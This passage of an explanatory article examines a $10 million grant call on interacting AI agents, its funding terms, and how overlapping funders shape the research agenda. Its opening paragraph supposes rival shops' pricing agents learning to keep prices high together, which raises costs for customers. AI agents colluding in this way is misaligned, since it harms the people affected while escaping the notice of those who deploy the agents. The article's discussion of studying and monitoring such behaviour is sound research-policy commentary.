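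The call is about AI agents that belong to different people or companies and deal with one another. Suppose two shops use AI agents to set their prices. Each agent might learn that a price cut always provokes another from its rival, and so keep its prices high. Customers would pay more even though neither shop had asked for this, and testing either agent alone might not reveal the problem. Researchers could apply to build realistic test environments, study how groups of agents behave, strengthen the systems that agents use to identify and trust one another, or develop ways to monitor large numbers of agents.

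Applicants could request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, for one or two years. The deadline was 8 August and decisions were due in autumn, so private management was not obviously faster than the Alignment Project's ten weeks. One selection criterion, "philanthropic fit", is whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which is a useful test of whether a grant would add anything. AISI set a similar condition in its Challenge Fund, so the test isn't unique to charities.

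By joining, ARIA shared the cost of finding and judging applicants from around the world. But taxpayers can't easily tell what they are paying for, because the announcements don't break down the $10 million by partner and each partner can attach its own conditions to the projects it supports.

The funders also had a large part in choosing the questions. The call names three recent publications as its inspiration, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. All three organisations had studied the subject, so they were well placed to write an agenda. But Google DeepMind also develops AI agents, and might lose money if researchers found that large groups of agents were unsafe to deploy.

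Separate public and charitable grants can reflect the same people's priorities. Irving's team ran the Alignment Project, and Resolution now has a small budget for its own grants. Buck Shlegeris advises the Alignment Project and runs Redwood, which Coefficient Giving supports. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA contribute to both the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call. In a field with few experts, some overlap is unavoidable and can prevent wasteful duplication. It also means that an idea these people consider unpromising may be hard to fund anywhere.

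A government can widen the agenda by asking people outside this circle to help write it and judge proposals. Canada has partly done this through CIFAR's grants to social scientists. These grants cover questions that a funder focused on catastrophic risks might have passed over, such as how persuasive chatbots are.
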